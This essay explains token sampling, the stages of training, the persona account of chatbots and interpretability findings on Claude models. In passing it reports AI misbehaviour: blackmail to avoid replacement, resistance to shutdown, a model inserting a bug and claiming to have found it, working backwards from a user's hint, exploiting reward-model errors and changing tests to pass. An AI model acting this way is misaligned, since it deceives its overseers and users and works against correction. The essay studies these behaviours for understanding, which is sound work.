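| Token | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
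| Berlin | 6 | 99.7% | 94% | 74% |
| Bonn | 3 | 0.2% | 5% | 16% |
| Paris | 2 | 0.03% | 2% | 10% |

At temperature 1, e to the power of 6, 3 and 2 gives about 403, 20 and 7. The total is 431, so Berlin gets 403/431, or 94%. Temperature 2 halves the scores to 3, 1.5 and 1, which also halves the gaps between them. Berlin is still the most likely answer, but the wrong answers come up in about one run out of four. The weights and the context are the same in all three columns. A product's developer can therefore make answers more varied, or make this error more common, without changing anything the model has learned.

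Other rules remove unlikely tokens before the draw. In top-k sampling, the software keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%. Cooper and colleagues used this rule with k set to 40. In top-p sampling, the software keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a set total. If that total were 90%, only Berlin would remain in the temperature 1 column, and the model could no longer answer "Paris".

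### What "the model chose" means here

Suppose two people ask a model for the capital of Germany at temperature 2, and one gets "Berlin" and the other "Paris". The weights and context were the same and only the random number differed, so the second answer doesn't show that the model believed Paris was the capital. If "the model chose Paris" means anything at this level, it means that the model gave Paris a probability of 10% and the random draw landed on it.

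But Berlin comes up in most runs because the weights and the context make it likely, so calling that result random would be just as misleading. When people say that a model chose something, it helps to ask how often it would do the same again. We learn a lot about the model in that context from an output that appears in 94 out of 100 runs, and much less from one that appears in 2.

A published transcript shows a single series of draws, which proves only that the output was possible. Suppose a model gives a disturbing reply to a prompt once in a thousand runs. Someone who tries the prompt 1,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing the reply at least once and can then publish it without mentioning the other runs. Similarly, 100 runs without a behaviour don't show that it never happens, because a behaviour that occurs in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 100.

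The probability of a reply's exact wording is a poor measure of how often a model says the same thing. Most long replies are extremely unlikely word for word, because the probability shrinks with every token, but a thousand differently worded replies may all give the same advice. Measuring how often a model gives that advice requires collecting many replies and counting those that give it.

Researchers can measure more directly how likely a model is to produce an exact passage. Cooper and colleagues ran a quotation from *The Great Gatsby* through the model once and multiplied the probabilities of its tokens, instead of generating text until the quotation appeared. For one older Llama model with 30 billion weights, the probability was 35%, so the model would produce the quotation in fewer than three attempts on average. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, which ordinary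 chatbot users don't have.

### Each word changes the next calculation

The software adds each token it picks to the context, so if it happens to draw "Paris", the next forward pass starts from "The capital of Germany is Paris". Nothing in that text marks "Paris" as an unlucky draw. Training may have made a correction likely at this point, but the network may also continue by describing the Seine. A small difference early in a reply can therefore lead to a very different ending.

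The same process makes a chain of thought useful. A dense model such as Llama 3 70B puts every token through the same 80 layers, whether the question is easy or hard. A model asked for 17 × 24 may have to produce the first digit of the answer after a single pass through those layers. If it first writes "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68", both results stay in the context for later passes to use, and only an addition remains. Each token of working also adds another pass through all 80 layers.

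Meta's results for Llama 3 70B suggest that writing out the working helps. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the model scored 83.6% when it got five example questions and answered without working. It scored 86.0% when it got no examples but wrote out its working. Because the number of examples also differed, the 2.4-point gap is not an exact measure of the effect of writing out the working.

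Written working can also pass on mistakes. If sampling produces "17 × 4 = 78" while the model is multiplying 17 by 24, later passes take 78 as input, and the likely answer becomes 418 instead of 408. The working is therefore part of the calculation, whether or not it accurately describes what happened inside the network.

### When text becomes action

In a chat, a sentence can directly do no worse than mislead or upset the reader. The same kind of output can have other effects in an agent loop, which repeats the cycle from the weather example. Software carries out the model's request and adds the result to the context. Lin argues that such a loop can work as a system that makes decisions, even though each call to the model still only predicts the next token.

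Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on a server. The model produces a request to list the folders. Software runs the request and adds the list to the context. The model then produces a request to delete a folder called "old_backups", and the software deletes it. In a chat window, the same request would have been advice that a person could ignore. The model calculates its output in the same way in both cases, but here the company has connected that output to software with permission to delete files.

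What an agent can do therefore depends on its permissions as well as its model. If the software could only read files, the request to delete the folder would fail. If it asked a person to confirm every deletion, someone might notice that the folder contained the only copy of the company's accounts. Without such limits, the company could lose its accounts even though the model "just predicts text".

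Long tasks also give unlikely outputs more chances to occur. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 1% chance of doing something nobody wants, such as deleting a file it should have kept. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through one step without such an act is 0.99, and the chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times. The chance of at least one unwanted act is:

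1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A 1% risk per step becomes a risk of about 10% over 10 steps, 63% over 100 steps, and more than 99% over 500 steps.

Real steps are not independent, because every step uses the same weights and most of the same context. If an unclear instruction could lead the model to delete the wrong files, that instruction is still in the context at the next step. Some tasks may therefore be risky at every step and others at none. Suppose one task in ten has a 10% risk at every step and the other nine have no risk. The average risk per step is still 1%. But over 100 steps, almost every risky task goes wrong and none of the others do, so the overall chance of a task going wrong is about 10%, rather than the 63% it would be if the steps were independent.

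Earlier steps can also change the risk of later ones. If an agent has failed several times to free up enough space, those failures remain in its context and may make a drastic deletion more likely. A note in the model's written reasoning, such as "the backups are probably not needed", can have the same effect many steps later. But an error message may lead the model to produce a more careful request, or a person may step in.

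If we know only that each of a task's 100 steps has an average 1% risk of an unwanted act, the risk of at least one such act in the whole task could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. It would be 1% if all the unwanted acts fell in the same one run out of a hundred, and 100% if every run contained exactly one. To find out where a particular agent falls in that range, testers have to run the whole task many times, with the same tools and permissions, and count the runs that contain an unwanted act.

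## How training sets the calculation and the character that speaks

Before training, a language model's weights are random numbers and its output is gibberish. During pretraining, software takes a piece of text, such as "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and runs the network on the words up to "is". It measures how badly the network predicted the next token, then changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with more text until it has gone through trillions of tokens.

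The measure of error is called the loss. It depends only on p, the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next:

loss = −ln p

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the weights with the lowest total loss on a passage also make the whole passage most probable.

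Suppose the network gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.10, so the loss is 2.30. For each weight, the software calculates a slope, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight were a little larger. It then applies this rule:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

With a step size of 0.01, a weight of 0.300 with a slope of 0.5 becomes 0.295, and one with a slope of −0.5 becomes 0.305. After every weight has changed, the network runs on the same words again and gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.12, which lowers the loss to 2.12. In practice, the software averages the slopes over many passages before each step, so one step rarely changes a single prediction this much.

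In pretraining, programmers write the layout of the network, the loss and the update rule, and they choose the text. None of their code contains a rule that "Berlin" follows "The capital of Germany is", and nobody has to type in the answer, because the next word is already in the text. Many Americans in the Searchlight survey believed that programmers wrote the rules for writing or that people typed in the answers, but pretraining involves neither.

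This is also why the makers don't know what procedure they have produced. They can read every weight, but a weight of 0.295 is the result of a huge number of small changes, made during training on passages about unrelated subjects. Even the broad habits of a finished model are hard to explain. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* calls the source of models' character traits "poorly understood" and describes shaping them as "more of an art than a science".

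### "It only predicts the next word"

"Next-word prediction" accurately describes the task on which pretraining scores a model, but the score doesn't specify how the model makes its predictions. The phrase therefore doesn't show that a model cannot calculate or reason, as people often conclude.

A training text might contain the problem 347 × 28 followed by its answer, 9,716. A network could lower its loss on such texts by storing common products. It could also learn that a number ending in 7 times a number ending in 8 gives a number ending in 6, which provides only the last digit. Or it could carry out the whole multiplication, which is the only one of these methods that gives the full answer to problems missing from the training text.

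In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic use this multiplication problem to argue that accurate prediction requires understanding the multiplication algorithm, just as predicting varied chess games requires understanding the rules of chess. The argument is good for a very accurate predictor, but a real model can do fairly well with partial methods. They also report that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, confirmed the sum in its working, answered "No", and then corrected itself. We therefore can't tell from the training objective alone whether a model reasons. To find out, we have to test what it can do and examine what happens inside it.

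The phrase "next-word prediction" is out of date for a finished chatbot. After pretraining, a model's probabilities estimate how a document would continue. Later training scores the model's answers by other standards. The model still outputs a probability for every possible next token, but these probabilities no longer describe how text on the internet usually continues.

### Three ways to train an assistant

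Post-training usually starts with developers collecting conversations that contain good replies and training the model on them with the same loss as before. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used 2.15 million conversations to turn their own small models into assistants. This took about 4 billion tokens of training, compared with 550 billion beforehand.

The next method uses preferences. Raters compare two replies to the same question, and a second network learns to give each reply a score, r, that fits their choices:

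P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that raters will prefer A 73% of the time. Developers then adjust the language model so that replies with high scores become more likely, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The scores may be unreliable for situations that the raters seldom saw. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour consisted of chats without tools. They suspect that the scoring network Anthropic used at the time was poor at scoring the behaviour of agents with tools.

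In reinforcement learning on tasks, the model makes several attempts and software checks the results, for example by running tests on a program the model wrote. Suppose one of four attempts passes and scores 1, while the others score 0. In a common version of the method, the strength of each update is the distance between the attempt's score and the average, which is 0.25 here. The update makes the tokens of the successful attempt more likely, with a strength of 0.75, and the tokens of each failed attempt less likely, with a strength of 0.25. No text supplies a correct next token. Because the software checks only the result, the update also strengthens any trick that helped an attempt pass, such as changing the tests.

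### Why post-training is not a filter

All three methods change the weights set during pretraining, so Lin rejects the idea that they add a removable filter over a neutral core. An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows the difference. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user offers two tasks and tosses a coin to decide between them. Heads means working out the odds of rolling a 7 with two dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The text stopped just before the result.

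The model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the text, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, it favoured whichever result led to the task Claude tends to prefer. Before post-training, the same model typically gave each result about 50%. Post-training had therefore changed the model's prediction of the coin flip. A filter on the assistant's replies could not have caused this, because the next word was part of the user's message.

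Training a model on a narrow subject can also change how it behaves on other subjects. Marks and colleagues describe research in which models trained to write insecure code later expressed a desire to harm people, in conversations unrelated to programming.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched automatically for more cases like this. They found 6,575 sets of ordinary-looking training examples that produced one of eight unrelated behaviours, including resistance to shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read some of the sets and tried to predict a behaviour each would cause were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the search favoured sets with hidden effects, the result doesn't show how often developers cause such effects by accident. Ye and colleagues do cite an accidental case, in which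 a set of business examples made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, an effect Anthropic discovered only after releasing the model.

### One speaker out of many

Pretraining text is full of people who want things and hide things from each other. Marks and colleagues show a story written partly by the model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its post-training. Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. The model can continue such a story sensibly only if its calculation accounts for what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

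Before post-training, a model has no default speaker and can produce lines for David, Linda or a stranger on a web forum, depending on the context. In post-training, developers train it on thousands or millions of conversations featuring the same helpful, polite speaker, and reward replies that suit that speaker. This makes that speaker the likely one whenever the context looks like a chat.

Marks and colleagues call this account the persona selection model. Pretraining gives the model a large stock of characters, or personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They credit the general idea to several earlier writers, including Shanahan, who in 2023 wrote with colleagues that chatbots play roles. On the role-play view, a chatbot that writes "I don't want to be switched off" is producing a line that suits the character in that context, though the line can still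 do damage if software acts on it.

The persona account treats each training example as evidence about what kind of character is speaking. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could explain the result with insecure code. Suppose the model's predictions initially fit a mixture of two speakers, with a 90% share for a careful programmer and 10% for someone who means harm. The careful programmer writes insecure code without being asked 1% of the time, and the malicious one does so 50% of the time. After one example of insecure code, the malicious speaker's share is:

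(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85

Now suppose the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security. Both speakers would probably have provided it, so the example isn't evidence for either one, and the share stays at 10%. This fits experiments in which researchers kept the same code but changed the training prompts to request insecure code explicitly, and the models no longer became broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to treat all training as this kind of updating, but the calculation shows why a model can learn different things from the same answer in different contexts.

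Early in post-training, the model also learns that the Assistant is an AI, which makes everything about AIs in the training text relevant to how the Assistant should speak. Much of that text is fiction. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it, and says it is afraid as the survivor shuts it down. A model that has learned to continue stories about machines has learned this pattern of an AI that resists and fears being shut down.

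Marks and colleagues saw a similar stock character when they wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it, including words about being careful not to reveal a secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", the standard example of a disastrous goal in writing about dangerous AI. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips. The researchers had supplied the premise of a secret goal and left the model to fill in what it was, so the reply shows what the model had learned about fictional AIs, not what Claude was aiming at before the prompt.

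The Assistant is also less stable than it seems in ordinary use. When a user's whole message was "{prompt}", a placeholder programmers use, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the rest of a computer program instead of replying as the Assistant, as if the conversation were a piece of code to continue.

### Testing whether stories about AI matter

In tests, Claude blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced. In a post quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic said it believed the original source of this behaviour was internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation.

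Tice and colleagues tested the general idea by training four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, that differed only in their training text about AI. One trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed documents about AI and documents about menacing non-human characters, which together made up about 9% of the pretraining text. The other two trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved either badly or well. The artificial documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

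The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either follow its developers' specification or secretly preserve its own values. The table shows how often each model, before any post-training, picked the bad action. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second.

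| What the model read | Situations like those in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect that carried over to situations they did not cover. The evidence about bad examples is weaker. A model choosing at random would pick the bad action 50% of the time, so 51% could mean that the model had no preference. In the second set of questions, the added documents made no difference. Removing text about AI helped, but the researchers removed nearly all of it, including sober technical articles, so the result doesn't show that frightening stories in particular were the problem.

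All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs picked the bad action 9% of the time in the first set of situations, compared with 34% for the one that had read ordinary text. The model that had read about badly behaved AIs also ended up better than the ordinary one, a result that anyone who claims frightening stories make chatbots dangerous has to explain. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

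These models were small, and they chose between written options instead of acting. Training each one took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so the researchers did not repeat the training to see how much the results vary by chance.

Kutasov and colleagues tested Anthropic's own models as agents. They first considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded blackmail, but concluded that post-training had mostly failed to cover such situations, so the model continued the scenario as a dramatic story about an AI. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. That fits the persona account, since post-training had attached good behaviour to a character called Claude.

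Researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The models' blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

This shows that training on stories can change what an agent does. It is weaker evidence for where the behaviour came from, because the researchers added good stories without removing the bad ones. Other remedies also worked. Training on conversations in which Claude advises a user about the user's own ethical dilemma, with no stories, almost eliminated the misbehaviour in a similar group of tests. If several different remedies work, the success of one can't identify the cause. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test, though *Agentic Misalignment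 in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other failures in recent models from across the industry.

The documents a model is trained on can also change what it learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how they were meant to behave, then gave them identical training in good behaviour, and the models ended up with different values.

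### What a role may not explain

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any character to imitate. Marks and colleagues point to networks that started with random weights and learned to win at chess and Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games or stories. Extended reinforcement learning on tasks could produce similar goal-directed behaviour in a language model, alongside or underneath the Assistant character.

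Marks and colleagues take this possibility seriously and set out a range of views. At one end, the network only simulates, and any goals are the character's. At the other, the network has its own goals and uses the character as a mask. They also describe a less dramatic possibility, in which training produces a simple mechanism for switching between characters.

A hypothetical model can speak as Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to speak as Bob when those Olympics come up and as Alice on every other subject. Neither character would be lying, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics and Alice is never asked about them. The user is still deceived, because the model switches characters to hide what it knows, and studying either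 character alone would not reveal the switch.

The importance of this objection depends on how much post-training adds. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining, and another in which small models seemed to learn from scratch how to solve hard chess puzzles. Their impression is that the persona account did not become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal, but this is an informal judgement by people who work on the models and like the theory.

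One explanation for why models resist shutdown doesn't involve a role or a story. A model that has been switched off can't finish its task, so training that rewards finished tasks may also strengthen whatever keeps the model running. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes this as the usual interpretation of such behaviour in tests. An older finding also suggests that post-training can contribute. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models with more RLHF expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. However, the models were answering questionnaires, and RLHF rewards replies that people like rather than finished tasks.

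A supporter of the persona account could reply that RLHF had selected a character with a stronger wish to continue. That is possible, but it shows how easily the account can be adjusted to fit new results. Marks and colleagues already attribute humanlike behaviour to the character and many strange errors to a poor performance of it. Because the account can explain both, it needs predictions that could fail. One such prediction was that documents about well-behaved AIs would improve a model's behaviour, and they did.

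Nobody has yet tested the account in the same way against long reinforcement learning on tasks. Tice and colleagues did not use such training. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning after training on their documents and stories, and the improvement lasted. But they rewarded harmless behaviour, which pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks when cheating earns the reward.

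## What tracing the calculation shows, and what the model says about itself

A network can get 347 × 28 right by recalling the product or by working it out, and you can't tell which from the answer alone. Interpretability researchers try to settle such questions by examining the numbers inside a model while it computes. They can read all of these numbers, but finding out what they stand for is hard.

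### From internal numbers to a graph of causes

Geva and colleagues found a recognisable pattern for every detector they checked in a small model. Detectors in large models are harder to interpret because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation, given in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), is that a model represents more concepts than it has detectors, so it has to spread concepts over many of them.

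Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in the model's internal numbers that tracks something a person can recognise, such as a word, a mood or the state of Texas. Suppose the vector at some position had only two entries, and the direction for Texas were (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives the strength of the feature. For the vector (3, 4) the strength is 5, and for (4, −3) it is 0, although the two vectors have the same length. (These numbers are invented, and real vectors have thousands of entries.)

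Nobody has a list of these directions in advance. To find them, Anthropic's researchers trained a second network to imitate the feed-forward layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Only a few of the second network's units, called features, are active at a time, which makes each one easier to interpret. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, uses the term "replacement model" for the original model with the second network in place of its feed-forward layers. The second network had 30 million features, and the researchers labelled features by reading passages that activated them.

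For a single prompt, the researchers then calculated how much each active feature raised or lowered later features and the score of the output token. They removed the weak links and grouped similar features by hand. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features affected one another and the output token.

The graph describes the replacement model, which imitates Claude imperfectly, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. To test it, the researchers turned a group of features up or down in Claude, let the forward pass continue, and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted. They chose the labels and groups before taking these measurements, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

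### A capital, a rhyme and a sum

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph of this calculation, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to raise the score of "Austin". The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, which the model could have learned simply because the two names often appear together in text.

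The interventions supported the longer route, with Texas as a middle step. When the researchers turned down the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they turned down the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but the model answered "Sacramento", which a stored link between Dallas and Austin can't explain.

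In the second case, the model received the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and added a line comparing the man's hunger to "a starving rabbit". Features for the rhyming words "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line, and not only when it reached the last word, as one might expect of a next-word predictor.

When the researchers turned down the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Adding a "green" feature from another poem changed the last word only if they added it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with a planted word 70% of the time. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

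The model still output one token at a time, as the simple account describes. But its calculation at the line break produced information that the model used several words later, through attention. Training can strengthen this, because reducing the loss on "rabbit" also adjusts the weights used at the line break.

The third case is the sum 36 + 59. One part of the graph worked with rough sizes, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a total near 92. Another part dealt only with the last digits, using a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

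The last-digit feature was also active in texts that don't look like sums. In one, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. If the model had just memorised the reference, the swap should not have produced a year ending in 8, the last digit of 9 + 9.

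### What the method misses

Tracing worked in these cases, but Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They stress that even those explanations capture only a small fraction of what the model computed. They describe the cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, but they can't guarantee that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere.

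The replacement model also takes its attention shares from the original model without explaining them. A graph can therefore show that information from one word affected another, but not why the network used that information. A harmful calculation may lie in the part that the graph leaves out. Lindsey and colleagues warn that failing to find one would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

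In another case, they gave the model a puzzle in which the first letters of four words spelled "bomb". The model wrote the word correctly, but the graph showed separate groups of features each contributing letters, and no feature for the whole word before the model wrote it. In the poem, by contrast, the model had represented "rabbit" well before writing it. A reader can't detect this difference from the text alone.

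Most of what language models do is still unexplained, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, its summary of this work for general readers. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also now an old model.

### The concepts a model can put into words

Some of the same researchers have since developed a tool that takes little enough computation to use on any prompt. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked important results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

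Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Suppose that a small nudge to the numbers in a middle layer makes the word "spider" more likely, either immediately or later in the text. The direction of that nudge then counts towards "spider". Because the effect varies with the context, the researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts. The averages for one layer form a table, J, which they use like this:

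lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here h is the vector at one position in that layer, norm rescales its numbers, and W is the table the model uses at the end of a forward pass to score every token. The result is a ranked list of words for any position and layer. The lists are mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they predict the next token. In between, they often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

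Neither the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" nor its answer, "8", mentions a spider, but "spider" appeared in the J-lens in the middle layers. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the model's internal vectors. In a simplified case where the first entry stands for "spider" and the second for "ant", the vector (5, 1, 7) would become (1, 5, 7). After the swap, the model answered "6".

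Swaps of this kind produced the expected new answer in 54% of 50 two-step questions for Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They also worked for planned rhymes. When Sonnet 4.5 was about to end a line with "coming fight", swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". This is the same kind of result as in the rabbit poem, obtained with a different method and a newer model.

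The researchers call the part of a vector that they can build from a few of these word directions its J-space component. This component is small, and most of the information about a concept lies outside it. To find out which part mattered, they split a concept's vector into its J-space component and the remainder, then swapped each separately. They did this in two experiments, one where the model had to name an item it had "thought of", such as a sport, and one where it had to answer a two-step question.

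| What the researchers exchanged | New item among the model's five likeliest answers | Two-step answer changed as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The part outside it | 5% | 28% |
| The part outside it, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the first experiment, the part inside the J-space made up only 6 to 7% of the variation in the concept's vector, but it influenced what the model reported far more than the rest did.

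In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. The model used one representation of the language to write and another to answer questions about it, and the replacement made the second wrong without disturbing the first.

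When researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position, the model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions. On two-step questions, the strongest version of this intervention reduced its accuracy to almost zero. Anthropic's summary for general readers describes Claude as having "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", which is broader than the results support. Performance on some demanding tasks collapsed, but the model kept much more of its ability to solve maths problems when it could write out the steps.

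### Why the researchers call it a workspace

The name comes from global workspace theory, which says that many specialised processes in the human brain run in parallel outside awareness, and that a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace where all of them can use it. The J-space resembles this workspace in that it holds little at once, many parts of the network read from it, and routine tasks often don't need it.

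Gurnee and colleagues claim that the model has something like access consciousness, which means that information is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. They take no position on whether the model has experiences, and whether access consciousness has anything to do with subjective experience is much disputed. They also don't claim to have found the brain's whole arrangement in a transformer, which has no loops within a forward pass and no obviously separate input modules.

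The researchers also acknowledge the J-lens's limits. It has a direction only for concepts that are single tokens, and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. The researchers can't make sense of some lists. They don't consider the J-lens sufficient for detecting dangerous plans, because a well-practised behaviour might bypass the J-space, as writing in Spanish did.

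Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they go further than the researchers and say that being conscious of something means that it has entered the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less". They see clear signs of shared availability in Claude and preliminary signs of self-monitoring, but they urge caution, partly because the model has no body and no lasting memory of events.

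Someone who rejects their theory can accept every measurement without concluding anything about consciousness. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, sensibly concludes that the findings don't show whether the model has subjective experience. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights, which matters because most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

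### Explanations that do not match the calculation

When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. They also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before. The explanation is partly right, since the model did use 6 + 9 to find the last digit. But the graph shows that it made a rough estimate of the total instead of carrying the 1.

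Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through adjustments to its weights, and nothing ensured that the two would agree. Dehaene and colleagues compare the mismatch to choice blindness, in which people give reasons for a choice they did not make.

The model gave this explanation after it had answered, so the explanation could not have affected the sum. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, but may leave out other things that affected the answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples, with different results.

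In the first example, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. The steps it wrote out matched the graph, which showed it finding the square root of 64. In the second example, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

The third example is the most troubling. The model again had to find the cosine of 23,423, then multiply it by 5, but this time the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, the value needed to make the final answer 4, when the true value, in radians, is about 0.755. The graph showed that the model had started from the user's answer and worked backwards, even though its written working looked like a calculation that led to that answer.

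Anyone who suspects that a hint is driving a model's answer can check without a graph by changing the hint and running the problem again. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's working changed to reach the new one. But in the square-root problem, the model got 8 for the square root of 64 whatever the user suggested.

Three hand-picked examples can't show how often a chain of thought leaves out what drove the answer. An experiment on Sonnet 4.5 measured a related rate, how often a written argument reveals a conflict inside the model. Gurnee and colleagues first asked the model to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the beginning of its reply, in which it chose the option it had rejected.

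Just after the forced choice, "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens, much more so than when the researchers had written in the model's preferred option. The replies did not show this conflict. In 88% of cases the model argued for the option it had rejected earlier, and in another 11% it ended its reply. When the researchers wrote in a factual error or an obviously wrong choice for someone else, the model argued for the error in only 3% of cases. A confident argument from a chatbot may therefore reveal little about what it would have chosen if nobody had written the start of its reply.

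Gurnee and colleagues found similar gaps in individual transcripts from Opus 4.6, a model released in 2026. In one, the model failed to find a bug in a program, inserted one itself and claimed to have found it. The J-lens showed "panic" as the model changed its approach and "fake" as it wrote that it would add the bug, before its own text contained any such word. In another transcript, the model silently replaced a tool's wrong result with the correct one, and "secret" appeared in the J-lens. These are single cases, and the appearance of "panic" in a list of words does not measure fear.

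Training can also produce such a gap directly. Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit known errors in the network that scored its replies and penalised it for mentioning them, so asking it why it behaved as it did would have been a poor way to find out. Lindsey and colleagues later found a feature for these errors that was active in all 100 chat prompts they tried, but in only one of the same prompts without the chat format. When they turned down this and related features, the probability that the model would begin one of the unrequested rhymes it added to raise its score fell from about 48% to 12%.

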